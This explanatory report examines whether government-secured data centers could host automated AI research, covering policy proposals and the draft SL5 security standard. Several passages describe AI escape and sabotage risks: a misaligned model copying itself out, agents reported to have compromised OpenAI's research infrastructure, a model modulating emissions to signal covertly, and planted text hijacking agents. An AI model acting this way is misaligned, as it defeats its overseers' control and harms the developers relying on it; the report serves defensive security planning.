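# Whether government-secured computing facilities could host automated AI research

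## What is a government-secured facility, and why would automated AI research be run in one?

A government-secured facility is a data center that a government owns, accredits for secret work, or helps protect against foreign states. The United States already has such facilities, mostly for nuclear weapons research and intelligence. Interest in using them for AI comes from the fact that the companies building the most capable ("frontier") models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now give a growing share of their own research to the models. If models come to do most of the work of building better models, the computers that run them will be an extremely valuable target for foreign intelligence services, and some people would like a government to help protect those computers.

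### Weights, agents and copies

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by a long and expensive computation called training. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Both need accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. People often count different kinds of chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power.

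Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that draws on 21 security experts, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and the size of the files on the scale of terabytes. Their size makes the weights easier to protect, because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and they are hard to send over a network unnoticed. Algorithms lack this protection because a researcher can memorise one.

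An agent is one running copy of a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it may write code, run a test, read the result and try again, perhaps for hours. Automated AI research is AI research and engineering in which agents do most of the work and people set the goals or check the results.

A developer can't use its best model for research while keeping the only copy sealed in a vault. For inference, the weights have to be in the accelerators' memory, and they are unencrypted there while the chip computes with them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights takes up at least 13 of them before the chips store anything about the task. Such a group of chips can serve only a limited number of agents at once, so a developer that wants thousands of agents must load the same weights into many groups. More agents are useful because researchers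 settle most questions about AI models by experiment, and many experiments can run side by side. Using a weaker model would reduce the incentive to steal it, but the model would also be worse at research.

A developer's inference fleet is all the accelerators that run its agents. The agents also need experiment compute, the accelerators on which they test ideas by training and evaluating other models. The two don't have to be inside the same security boundary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would put inference in isolated "weight enclaves" and run the experiments in a wider "SL5 network" around them, which would itself be cut off from the internet.

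### How far the automation has come

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

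These are measures of use, and it would be a mistake to read them as measures of replacement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the point about the 3.1 figure: it shows how much work people hand to agents, and leaves open how many researchers the agents could stand in for. OpenAI's own data point the same way. Over the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. (An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.)

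The same month, Anthropic published a different measure, an index that grades work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from under 1% in February, and none of it at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among the caveats the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The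 increase is large enough that some of it is surely real, but the 26% figure is highly uncertain.

In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released an outside assessment of Anthropic after spending 11 weeks on its internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. That is a good reason to want the strongest model for automated research, though self-reports are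 weak evidence, and the estimated pace of progress rose less than twofold. Others can check the result only in part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying the details could show others how to go faster.

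Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). So by late 2026 agents do much of the work of AI research at two leading companies, though people still make most of the decisions. A security plan that takes years to carry out has to be designed for the level of automation in 2028 or later.

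### Whom the facility has to stop

Thiergart and colleagues see protecting a company close to full automation as a primary reason to build very secure facilities. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model is more valuable for research inside the company than for serving customers, and foreign states have strong incentives to steal the model or sabotage the work.

The usual yardstick for defences against such theft comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels, each of which corresponds to a class of attacker:

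- SL1 should stop amateurs, and the scattershot attacks that better groups aim at everyone.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who look for an easy opening and put limited effort into any one target.
- SL3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders, such as an employee who means to steal.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking services.
- SL5 should stop the operations to which those same services give top priority.

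The last level, SL5, demands much more than the one before it. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) sketches how such a campaign might look. Hackers probe the network while recruiters approach the staff, a logistics team tampers with hardware before delivery, and specialists read secrets from the building's power use and radio emissions. Nevo argues in the same article that a project needs SL5 only if it is important enough that it must be protected even from a state's top-priority operations. Whether automated research meets that condition depends on how capable one expects the resulting models to be.

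Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. A public chatbot needs that connection, but AI systems doing research have in-house users, so a developer could, at least in principle, cut them off from outside networks altogether.

Many of the security measures that keep spies out of a facility would also keep AI agents from escaping it. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

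None of this shows that the government has to provide the security. IAPS argues that private firms tend to underinvest in security because they suffer only part of the harm a breach causes, and it judges that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. But IAPS also notes in the same report that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems. A facility is "government-secured" if the government vouches for its security, whichever of RAND's security levels it reaches.

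### SCIFs and accreditation

A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building built and accredited for highly classified material. It may be a single windowless office or a whole data center. Guards and locks control who enters, staff leave phones and fitness trackers outside, computers are not connected to outside networks, and the construction keeps sound and electronic signals from leaking.

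A SCIF needs accreditation as well as physical security. Accreditation is the formal approval that a facility or computer system needs before it may handle classified information. To grant it, a responsible government official compares the facility or system with a written standard and accepts any remaining risk in writing. The building and the computers inside it need separate approvals, and a substantial change to either can require its approval to be reconsidered.

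Officials wrote these standards to protect secrets in general, long before AI model weights needed protection. Thiergart and colleagues use the SCIF rules as their base but expect that SL5 may need an updated version with additions for AI data centers. Government accreditation therefore may not be enough for SL5, and a private building could in principle reach SL5 without it.

### Four routes

A developer could obtain a government-secured facility in four ways, which differ mainly in who owns what.

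| Route | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing government machines | The government, often with a contractor as operator | The government | The site's own guard force, under federal rules |
| Accredited commercial clouds | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company | The company's cleared staff, under government rules |
| New campuses on federal land | Usually a private developer, on leased ground | The developer or its tenant | The developer inside its fence; federal guards may hold the outer perimeter |
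| Private campuses hardened with government help | The AI company or its landlord | The AI company or its cloud provider | The company, with government vetting, intelligence or advice |

El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is an example of an existing government machine. It is already on a guarded site, but it is used to simulate nuclear weapons, and an AI company would be a guest user. Accredited clouds are closer to ordinary commercial services. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies run separate data centers for secret and top-secret government work, with government agencies as the customers.

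The third route is to build a facility on empty land leased from the federal government. The lease provides the site and perhaps an outer fence, but the building's security depends on what the developer constructs and whether anyone accredits it.

Private efforts to secure AI computing have already begun without government involvement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. But a company may lack the state's power to investigate people. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever suffice for SL5, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal authority. Their draft also lets the company's own security chief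 act as the accrediting authority, which is a much weaker check than approval by an outside official.

Federal land, national laboratories and classified facilities are different things, though public discussion tends to conflate them. Federal land is land that the federal government owns. A national laboratory is a research institution that the Department of Energy sponsors and a university or company usually operates. A classified facility is any place with the approval described above. Livermore is all three. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is also on federal land, but outside scientists use its Frontier supercomputer for unclassified work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory does unclassified research on land that belongs to the University of California. The former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, is on federal land but has no national laboratory, and a defense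 contractor's SCIF in a Virginia office park is a classified facility on private land. A promise to build AI data centers "on federal land" therefore does not mean that they will be classified facilities.

Each route must supply enough secured capacity, early enough, with people able to run it. Capacity includes chips and facility power, which is all the electricity a site draws. A shortage of secure capacity may shift work to other models. After OpenAI required its strongest model, Astra, to run in higher-security environments in August 2026, the chips allocated to Astra-class work in the training runs it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, and growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Timing matters because OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March 2028, while the task force behind the draft SL5 standard hopes to make that level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029.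 Staffing matters because agents need people to direct them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so a facility that keeps researchers out, or takes a year to clear them, would leave many of its agents idle.

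## Who proposes moving frontier AI into secured facilities, and who objects?

Proposals for the US government to house frontier AI date back at least to 2023, when models could do very little AI research. Some call for the government to lead the development of the technology, usually in a new "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Others call for hardened data centers but would leave the research to the companies. Most of the objections concern a government-led project and are much weaker against proposals that only secure the data centers.

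### Proposals for a government-led project

The economist Samuel Hammond made an early proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He calls for government-owned, air-gapped data centers (disconnected from outside networks), perhaps under the Department of Energy. He would sort AI research into three tiers of risk. Companies could extend existing models as before. To build something a little stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. The riskiest work, including the largest training runs, could happen only in the government facilities, under official oversight.

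Hammond wants the air gap mainly to keep powerful models from escaping onto the internet. He also wants the government to pay for models larger than any company could profitably build, so that researchers learn early how such models go wrong. He budgets several billion dollars for this, at a time when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. He discusses training and testing models, but not running many copies of one.

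The best-known version came a year later from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at intellectual work) and then superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He presents this mainly as a forecast. The government might put AI researchers on the military payroll, but he thinks a joint venture among the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government is more likely, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF (a facility secured for handling classified information), under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. The venture would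 build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and the government would ultimately guard the data centers.

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about security. He thinks a private company probably can't protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them a top priority, because the defence would need help from US intelligence agencies and infrastructure that only a government has. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of a technology with such military power.

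Five months later the idea reached the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The commission's first recommendation for 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, according to the text in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*. Its proposed measures included long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and, as MeriTalk reported, a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. The commission gave no specific investment plan. Contracts and priority ratings would help companies build more, but neither would by itself move a model into a secured building.

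*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a national project in much more detail. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and data center builders. They conclude that the Department of Energy is the most likely overseer, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security, and that the AI companies would do the work. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that a government could run frontier AI research day to day.

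Private investors and the government would also share the cost. Harris and Harris expect a project to cost significantly more each year than the roughly $300 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Private investors would keep paying for better models and share the profits from any that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and control of the AI systems, which investors have little reason to fund.

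Harris and Harris want a new site far from cities, because several teams studying the matter have tentatively concluded that no retrofit of an existing data center could meet the necessary standard. They would power the site with 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines, which they estimate could run about 2 million H100s, or at least ten times the computing power of any single site in January 2025. They would keep everything in one region, because intelligence specialists warned them that the links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable.

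Harris and Harris worry about sabotage as well as theft. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data center, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. A developer in a race would then have to stop work or continue in a less secure building, where its model weights would be easier to steal. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted the details of the attacks.

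### Proposals to harden the buildings

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would keep the data centers in private hands. In 2025 it proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, some of them on federal land. A 5-gigawatt cluster would have been around 50 times larger than the biggest ones at the time. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in exchange the companies would commit to stronger security. IFP argues that a company that spends heavily on defences against Chinese state hackers may fall behind competitors that don't, so none of them wants to go first, and that faster access to power is the most valuable thing the government can offer them.

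IFP designed the zones around training, and expected companies to put the data centers that serve users closer to those users. Earlier in the same series, IFP suggested that if power ran short, policymakers might try to reserve new American supply for training at the expense of inference. Automated research doesn't fit this division well. An agent that works for hours on an experiment doesn't need to be near users, so it could run in a remote zone as easily as a training job. But it is still inference, so a rule that put training first would leave less power for the automated researchers that a secured campus is supposed to protect.

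Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five security levels, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it at SL5. Nevo therefore proposes that the Defense or Energy Department begin with small pilots that run models but do not pretrain them (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). The pilots would test security technology and train staff, and could house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with private organisations, as it does the national laboratories.

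Nevo mainly wants the government to have the option of using SL5 security. Agencies would spend two or three years developing the tools for it, and nobody would have to adopt all of them until the models became important enough. The tools would be useful to both private companies and a national project.

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a design for the inference part. It splits a facility's computers into strictly separate sections, uses links that carry data in one direction only, and relies on mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says that developers can build such a facility today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than what Harris and Harris heard from their experts. The design has a narrow range of uses because it limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access. RAND recommends it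 for national security, emergency response and pilots.

A research fleet would strain those limits because researchers change their software constantly and want to switch to a better model as soon as one is ready. The design might still suit them if the protected section only ran the model and the agents' code ran elsewhere, much as in the draft SL5 standard.

### How many agents would the facilities hold?

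| Proposal | Who would own the facility | Stated size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | The government | Several billion dollars | Risky training runs and tests |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | A joint venture of companies and government | A trillion-dollar cluster | Building AGI, then automated research |
| Harris and Harris | A public-private partnership under the Energy Department | 3 to 5 GW, about 2 million H100s | Training and inference |
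| IFP | Private companies | At least 5 GW per cluster | Mostly training |
| Nevo | The government, with private partners | Tens of billions of dollars | Inference in the pilots, then full-scale use |

Hammond and Nevo don't give a size in chips, megawatts or agents. The sizes from IFP and from Harris and Harris are more useful, but they are in gigawatts and chips, which would have to be converted into agents to know how large a research workforce would fit.

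In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 there could be enough GPUs to run AI agents equivalent to 100 million human researchers working day and night. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word) and that frontier models cost about as much per token as they did when he wrote. Together, the agents would produce around 14 trillion tokens a day, which he likens to an internet's worth of text. He expects GPU fleets to total tens of millions of chips, some of which he would set aside for experiments.

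It's unclear how much of this Aschenbrenner imagines inside the secure site. When he writes about the government project, he mentions a hundred million AGIs automating AI research but gives no figure for the chips or power they would need there. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that a million H100 equivalents draw roughly one gigawatt. At that rate, 20 million would draw about 20 gigawatts, as much as four of IFP's smallest clusters. His forecasts to Patel of 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 by 2030 cover only training clusters, so inference chips would need additional power.

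Aschenbrenner's own reasoning suggests that a much smaller fleet might do nearly as well. Because agents would still have to wait for experiments, which need scarce chips, he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress perhaps tenfold, an estimate he regards as conservative. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. If extra researchers add so little without extra chips, a facility with a tenth of the agents could lose far less than nine tenths of the benefit, provided it had access to enough compute for experiments. The missing figure therefore matters, because a secured facility for a few hundred thousand agents is a very different undertaking from one for a hundred million.

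### Objections to a central project

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for a large national AI program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat who works at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single product, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced technology with many uses. Chessen and Martell think AGI will be valuable in countless fields, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. They argue that inventing it won't be enough, and that the country that applies AI most effectively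 will gain the most from it.

Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that civilian uses can come afterwards. Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and nuclear power stations followed the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. They partly blame its association with weapons for the loss of public trust that held it back, even though they count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States over 70 years.

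Much of this dispute depends on how valuable a lead in automated research would be. If agents can compress a decade of progress into a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival who steals the weights gains an enormous amount, and a short delay in wide adoption is acceptable. Wartime secrecy is much harder to justify if agents only double the pace of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to a doubling, but it is based on benchmark scores, and the pace may still be rising.

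Chessen and Martell also object that secret, centralized development would concentrate power in the hands of a few. Defenders of a government project answer that power will become concentrated anyway. Aschenbrenner would rather trust the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders than the good character of a few chief executives. He points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that this time the Senate should confirm key officials. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk to researchers without going through management, and want explicit protection for whistleblowers. But they leave some questions open, including how many people must approve a major decision and who would test the chain of command.

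The objection seems strongest here, because the checks Aschenbrenner relies on mostly work slowly and in public, while he expects the project to face life-or-death decisions under conditions that shift every week. The objection has little force against IFP's zones, where several companies would keep competing. Chessen and Martell themselves say that the most expensive models will need protection from theft and manipulation.

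Critics also worry that secrecy would slow the work down. Chessen and Martell expect that trying to lock up AGI knowledge would stifle American progress and probably fail, because the methods have been spreading around the world since 2017. Supporters concede part of this objection. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his early atomic research funding and got only $6,000. Harris and Harris consider government security clearances far too slow and would accept private background checks of equal quality. They also want faster approval of the software that AI researchers use. Nevo would prepare the security tools now and decide later how many of them to use. This avoids slowing anyone down in the meantime, but researchers who had never worked under the restrictions might then have to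 accept them all at once, probably during a crisis.

Both sides expect China to react. Chessen and Martell fear a militarized race that the United States might lose, because AI needs vast amounts of power and China adds about five times as much generation each year. Harris and Harris agree that nobody could hide a project of this size, and that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American one. They argue that China will do the same if a private company gets close to superintelligence, which is plausible. However, they also want the project to include offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the first day, and they accept that this risks escalation. Such operations would threaten China much more than tighter data center security would.

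### Would the government do it?

Some people think the debate is moot because the government will never take over. IAPS held a forecasting workshop where six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts considered what role the government might play in developing an automated researcher that achieves ten years of AI progress in one year. According to economist Sebastien Laye's Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the participants saw advantages in government leadership, especially for security and coordination, but were very sceptical that officials could manage the research directly when private companies employ most of the talent. They saw a clearer role for the government as a security partner.

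Laye concludes that a second Manhattan Project is "not feasible and not even in the cards". That goes further than the scepticism he reports, and he had only eleven participants. His conclusion also matters less for Aschenbrenner's forecast than it might seem, because Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture in which people from the companies still do the research. Laye himself recommends a fairly similar partnership, in which the government would help to coordinate computing power and protect the work from foreign states. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program that hastened Covid vaccines.

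Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a shock, such as an AI system doing something frightening enough or the discovery of a major Chinese theft. He compares this to the pandemic, which hardly anyone took seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. Harris and Harris object that Congress would probably pay for a project only after AI had become obviously dangerous, when there would be no time left to build the secure facilities. By late 2026, when Aschenbrenner's forecast window opened, private companies still controlled the leading American models.

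In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an executive order that made federal land available for AI data centers and set some initial security requirements for the companies involved. The order fell well short of a project to move frontier AI into secured facilities. IFP judged the security requirements too weak to protect strategically important models. It also objected that the order required clean energy only and did too little to speed up permits.

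CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the largest AI companies, is working with the contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defence agencies, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). This would bring the kind of computing that AI developers use into classified buildings, but the developers' own research would stay outside.

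## What must a facility have to keep out the most capable states?

People who want to move frontier AI into secured facilities have written more about who should own the facilities than about how to build them. The most detailed public design is version 0.1 of a draft standard, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a nonprofit whose 100-person technical group includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but caution that those they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

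The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants a company to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In six months a company can tighten its monitoring and rewrite its access rules, but it can't build a shielded building or get a new security feature designed into a chip. Someone has to start that work years earlier, perhaps before anyone is sure it will be needed.

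### What the facility protects

The attacker in the draft has 1,000 experts, $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and access that the state's agencies have built up over decades. It can also plant hostile text or data for the models to read.

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect more than the weights. They begin with "covered models", those a company judges capable enough to need SL5. They add research and software that would help a rival build something comparable, the models' input data (which an attacker could poison) and their output (on which a rival could train an imitation). A separate RAND report covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. A company whose agents continually produce such insights has to protect the places where the agents test them as well as the place where the model runs.

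### Where the model runs and where its experiments run

Suppose an agent has an idea for a better training method and wants to try it on a small model. Under the draft, the agent's own model runs in a weight enclave, which contains as little software as possible. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave. The company must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters, and the accelerators run only signed programs.

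The agent writes the code for its experiment and sends it out of the enclave to the wider SL5 network. There the code runs in a confined machine with few privileges, so it doesn't have to pass the full human review first. The model then uses the results to choose what to try next. The draft caps how much data can leave an enclave, so that smuggling out the weights would take too long to be practical. The cap will probably slow research somewhat, and nobody has settled where to set it.

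Neither network connects to the internet. If the agent needs a new paper, dataset or software library, the file first goes to a physically separate staging area. There, automated tools search the file for hostile content, such as poisoned training data or text written to hijack a model, and people review what the tools flag.

This last step is one of the weakest parts of the design. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods can't stop sophisticated attackers, and they don't know whether better ones will arrive in time. AI research depends heavily on outside papers and code, so an agent might eventually read something that a foreign intelligence service wrote to hijack it. Isolation would still help, because a hijacked agent would have no easy way to send data to the attacker. But it could covertly sabotage experiments, which may be nearly as useful to a rival.

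Enclaves also need accelerator chips that resist physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that current protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

Dividing work between the enclave and the wider network is also harder than the example suggests. Training a small model on a new recipe can happen outside the enclave, but fine-tuning the company's strongest model has to happen inside, with signed code only, because the accelerators need the model's weights. The same is true of interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether their proposed checks on code are feasible for such work. If much of the valuable research needs the strongest model, much of the experiment compute will fall under the strictest rules, and agents will often have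 to wait for someone to approve their code.

One suggestion in the draft would partly ease this. The protected model would send out only high-level plans, and less capable models in the wider network would write the code and run the experiments. The company would need fewer copies of the best model, but it would be using weaker models for the engineering, where agents have so far been most useful.

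### The building

All of this hardware, along with every desk from which someone can reach it, belongs in what the draft calls a Red Zone. A Black Zone is any area with no network path to protected information. The two may share a building. The rules for Red Zones come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US government's standard for SCIFs, with some additions:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous enclosure that also blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and pipes, ducts and cables must pass through without leaving a gap.
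- Shielding keeps radio signals in, and special equipment steadies the power supply so that nobody can learn from the power lines what the computers are doing. The government calls such measures TEMPEST. Wireless devices are banned.
- Every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors with a small space between them, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- Motion detectors and door sensors must bring a response within 5 minutes where secret material lies open, or 15 minutes where staff lock it away.
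- Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the Red Zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Ordinary SCIF rules ask for this only when the traffic is unencrypted, but the draft asks for it in every case.
- Inside the enclaves, the computers sit in shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

Putting shielded racks inside a shielded room provides a backup if the room's shielding fails. It also helps guard against an advanced model that deliberately varies its computer's emissions to send a hidden message, perhaps to a receiver elsewhere in the building. The task force hasn't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. It also hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack, a choice that could greatly affect the cost.

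A company need not follow every SCIF rule. If it feared only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, it could apply a smaller set of rules than if it also feared sabotage, escaping models and stolen ideas. Automated research seems to need the larger set, because its ideas are worth stealing and an attacker could do serious damage by corrupting its results.

Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask in an appendix whether certification by the company's own security chief gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The government has inspectors with long experience of SCIFs who could assess at least the physical parts.

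### Converting a finished building

The draft warns that companies can't retrofit these capabilities on short notice. It doesn't go through the requirements one at a time, but some are clearly harder to add than others. Contractors can fit new doors, alarms and protected cables to a finished building. They could probably replace the racks too, if the power and cooling connections fit.

The enclosure and its shielding are much harder to add later, because they have to be continuous. Builders would need to reach beneath the floor, above the ceiling and behind every pipe, with the computers in the way, and one badly sealed opening could make the shielding ineffective. An AI data center needs far more power and cooling than an ordinary secure office, so it has more and larger openings to seal. The draft therefore calls for designers to build in the emissions controls from the start wherever practicable.

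Distance from public areas and security features inside the chips can't be added later. The draft recommends layers of fences and controlled areas around the Red Zone and says that they should influence the choice of site, since the owner of a data center beside a public road can't move it. The chip manufacturer has to include the security features before it finalises the design.

A finished building may also contain equipment that its owner bought without much thought about espionage. The draft asks companies to screen their suppliers and inspect critical hardware. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage buying components from China. These measures are easier to carry out before the power and cooling equipment is installed.

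Older data centers are hard to convert for AI even without added security. *Retrofit Modernization Strategies*, from the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE, describes crews having to upgrade them while the buildings remain in operation, working around legacy equipment and outdated documentation. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that owners rarely convert older data centers for AI, because AI uses so much more power per square foot. These sources are about power and cooling, and a security retrofit would add shielding to that work.

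The comparison between old and new buildings may also matter less than it seems. If AI companies already prefer to build from scratch, the practical choice is whether to include the shielding in the data centers they are designing now. A campus that opens in 2028 without shielding will probably never get it unless the owner is willing to empty the halls and leave expensive accelerators idle for months.

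On the public evidence, converting an existing building looks possible if it is stripped to its shell, but this would save little time over building a new one. Jeremie and Edouard Harris reached a stronger conclusion, reporting that no retrofit could meet the necessary standard. Their sources may know of obstacles that are not public.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much more an SL5 building would cost than an ordinary AI data center, or how much longer it would take to build. Thiergart and colleagues give neither figure. Sella Nevo's figure of "tens of billions of dollars" covers entire full-scale facilities, not just their security. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) argue in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that building in security from the start lowers the cost of fixing problems later, but they give no numbers. Accelerators are usually the largest expense in an AI data center,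 so even expensive shielding might be a modest share of the total. A delay could be worse, because chips lose value quickly and a competitor without shielding would already be using its chips.

### How much has to be inside, and how far it can spread

Under the draft, agents' experiments run on the SL5 network, and all of that network's hardware has to be in Red Zones. The experiments therefore can't run in cheaper data centers outside the secured facility. A company with as many accelerators for experiments as for inference would need about twice as much secured space as it would for inference alone.

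The researchers' offices must be secured too. A researcher in San Francisco can work with a data center in another state, but only from a Red Zone, which all but the most thoroughly vetted staff need an escort to enter.

A developer could reduce the burden by running experiments it considers not sensitive, such as tests of routine software, on ordinary machines and bringing the results in through the staging area. That would work as long as the experiments revealed nothing about the company's methods. But agents would have to judge this thousands of times a day, and a single mistake could put a valuable idea on an insecure machine.

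Each enclave must also be in a single physical facility. A company may have several enclaves at different sites, but it can't connect them directly by network. It has to move any data too large for the outbound cap on encrypted drives.

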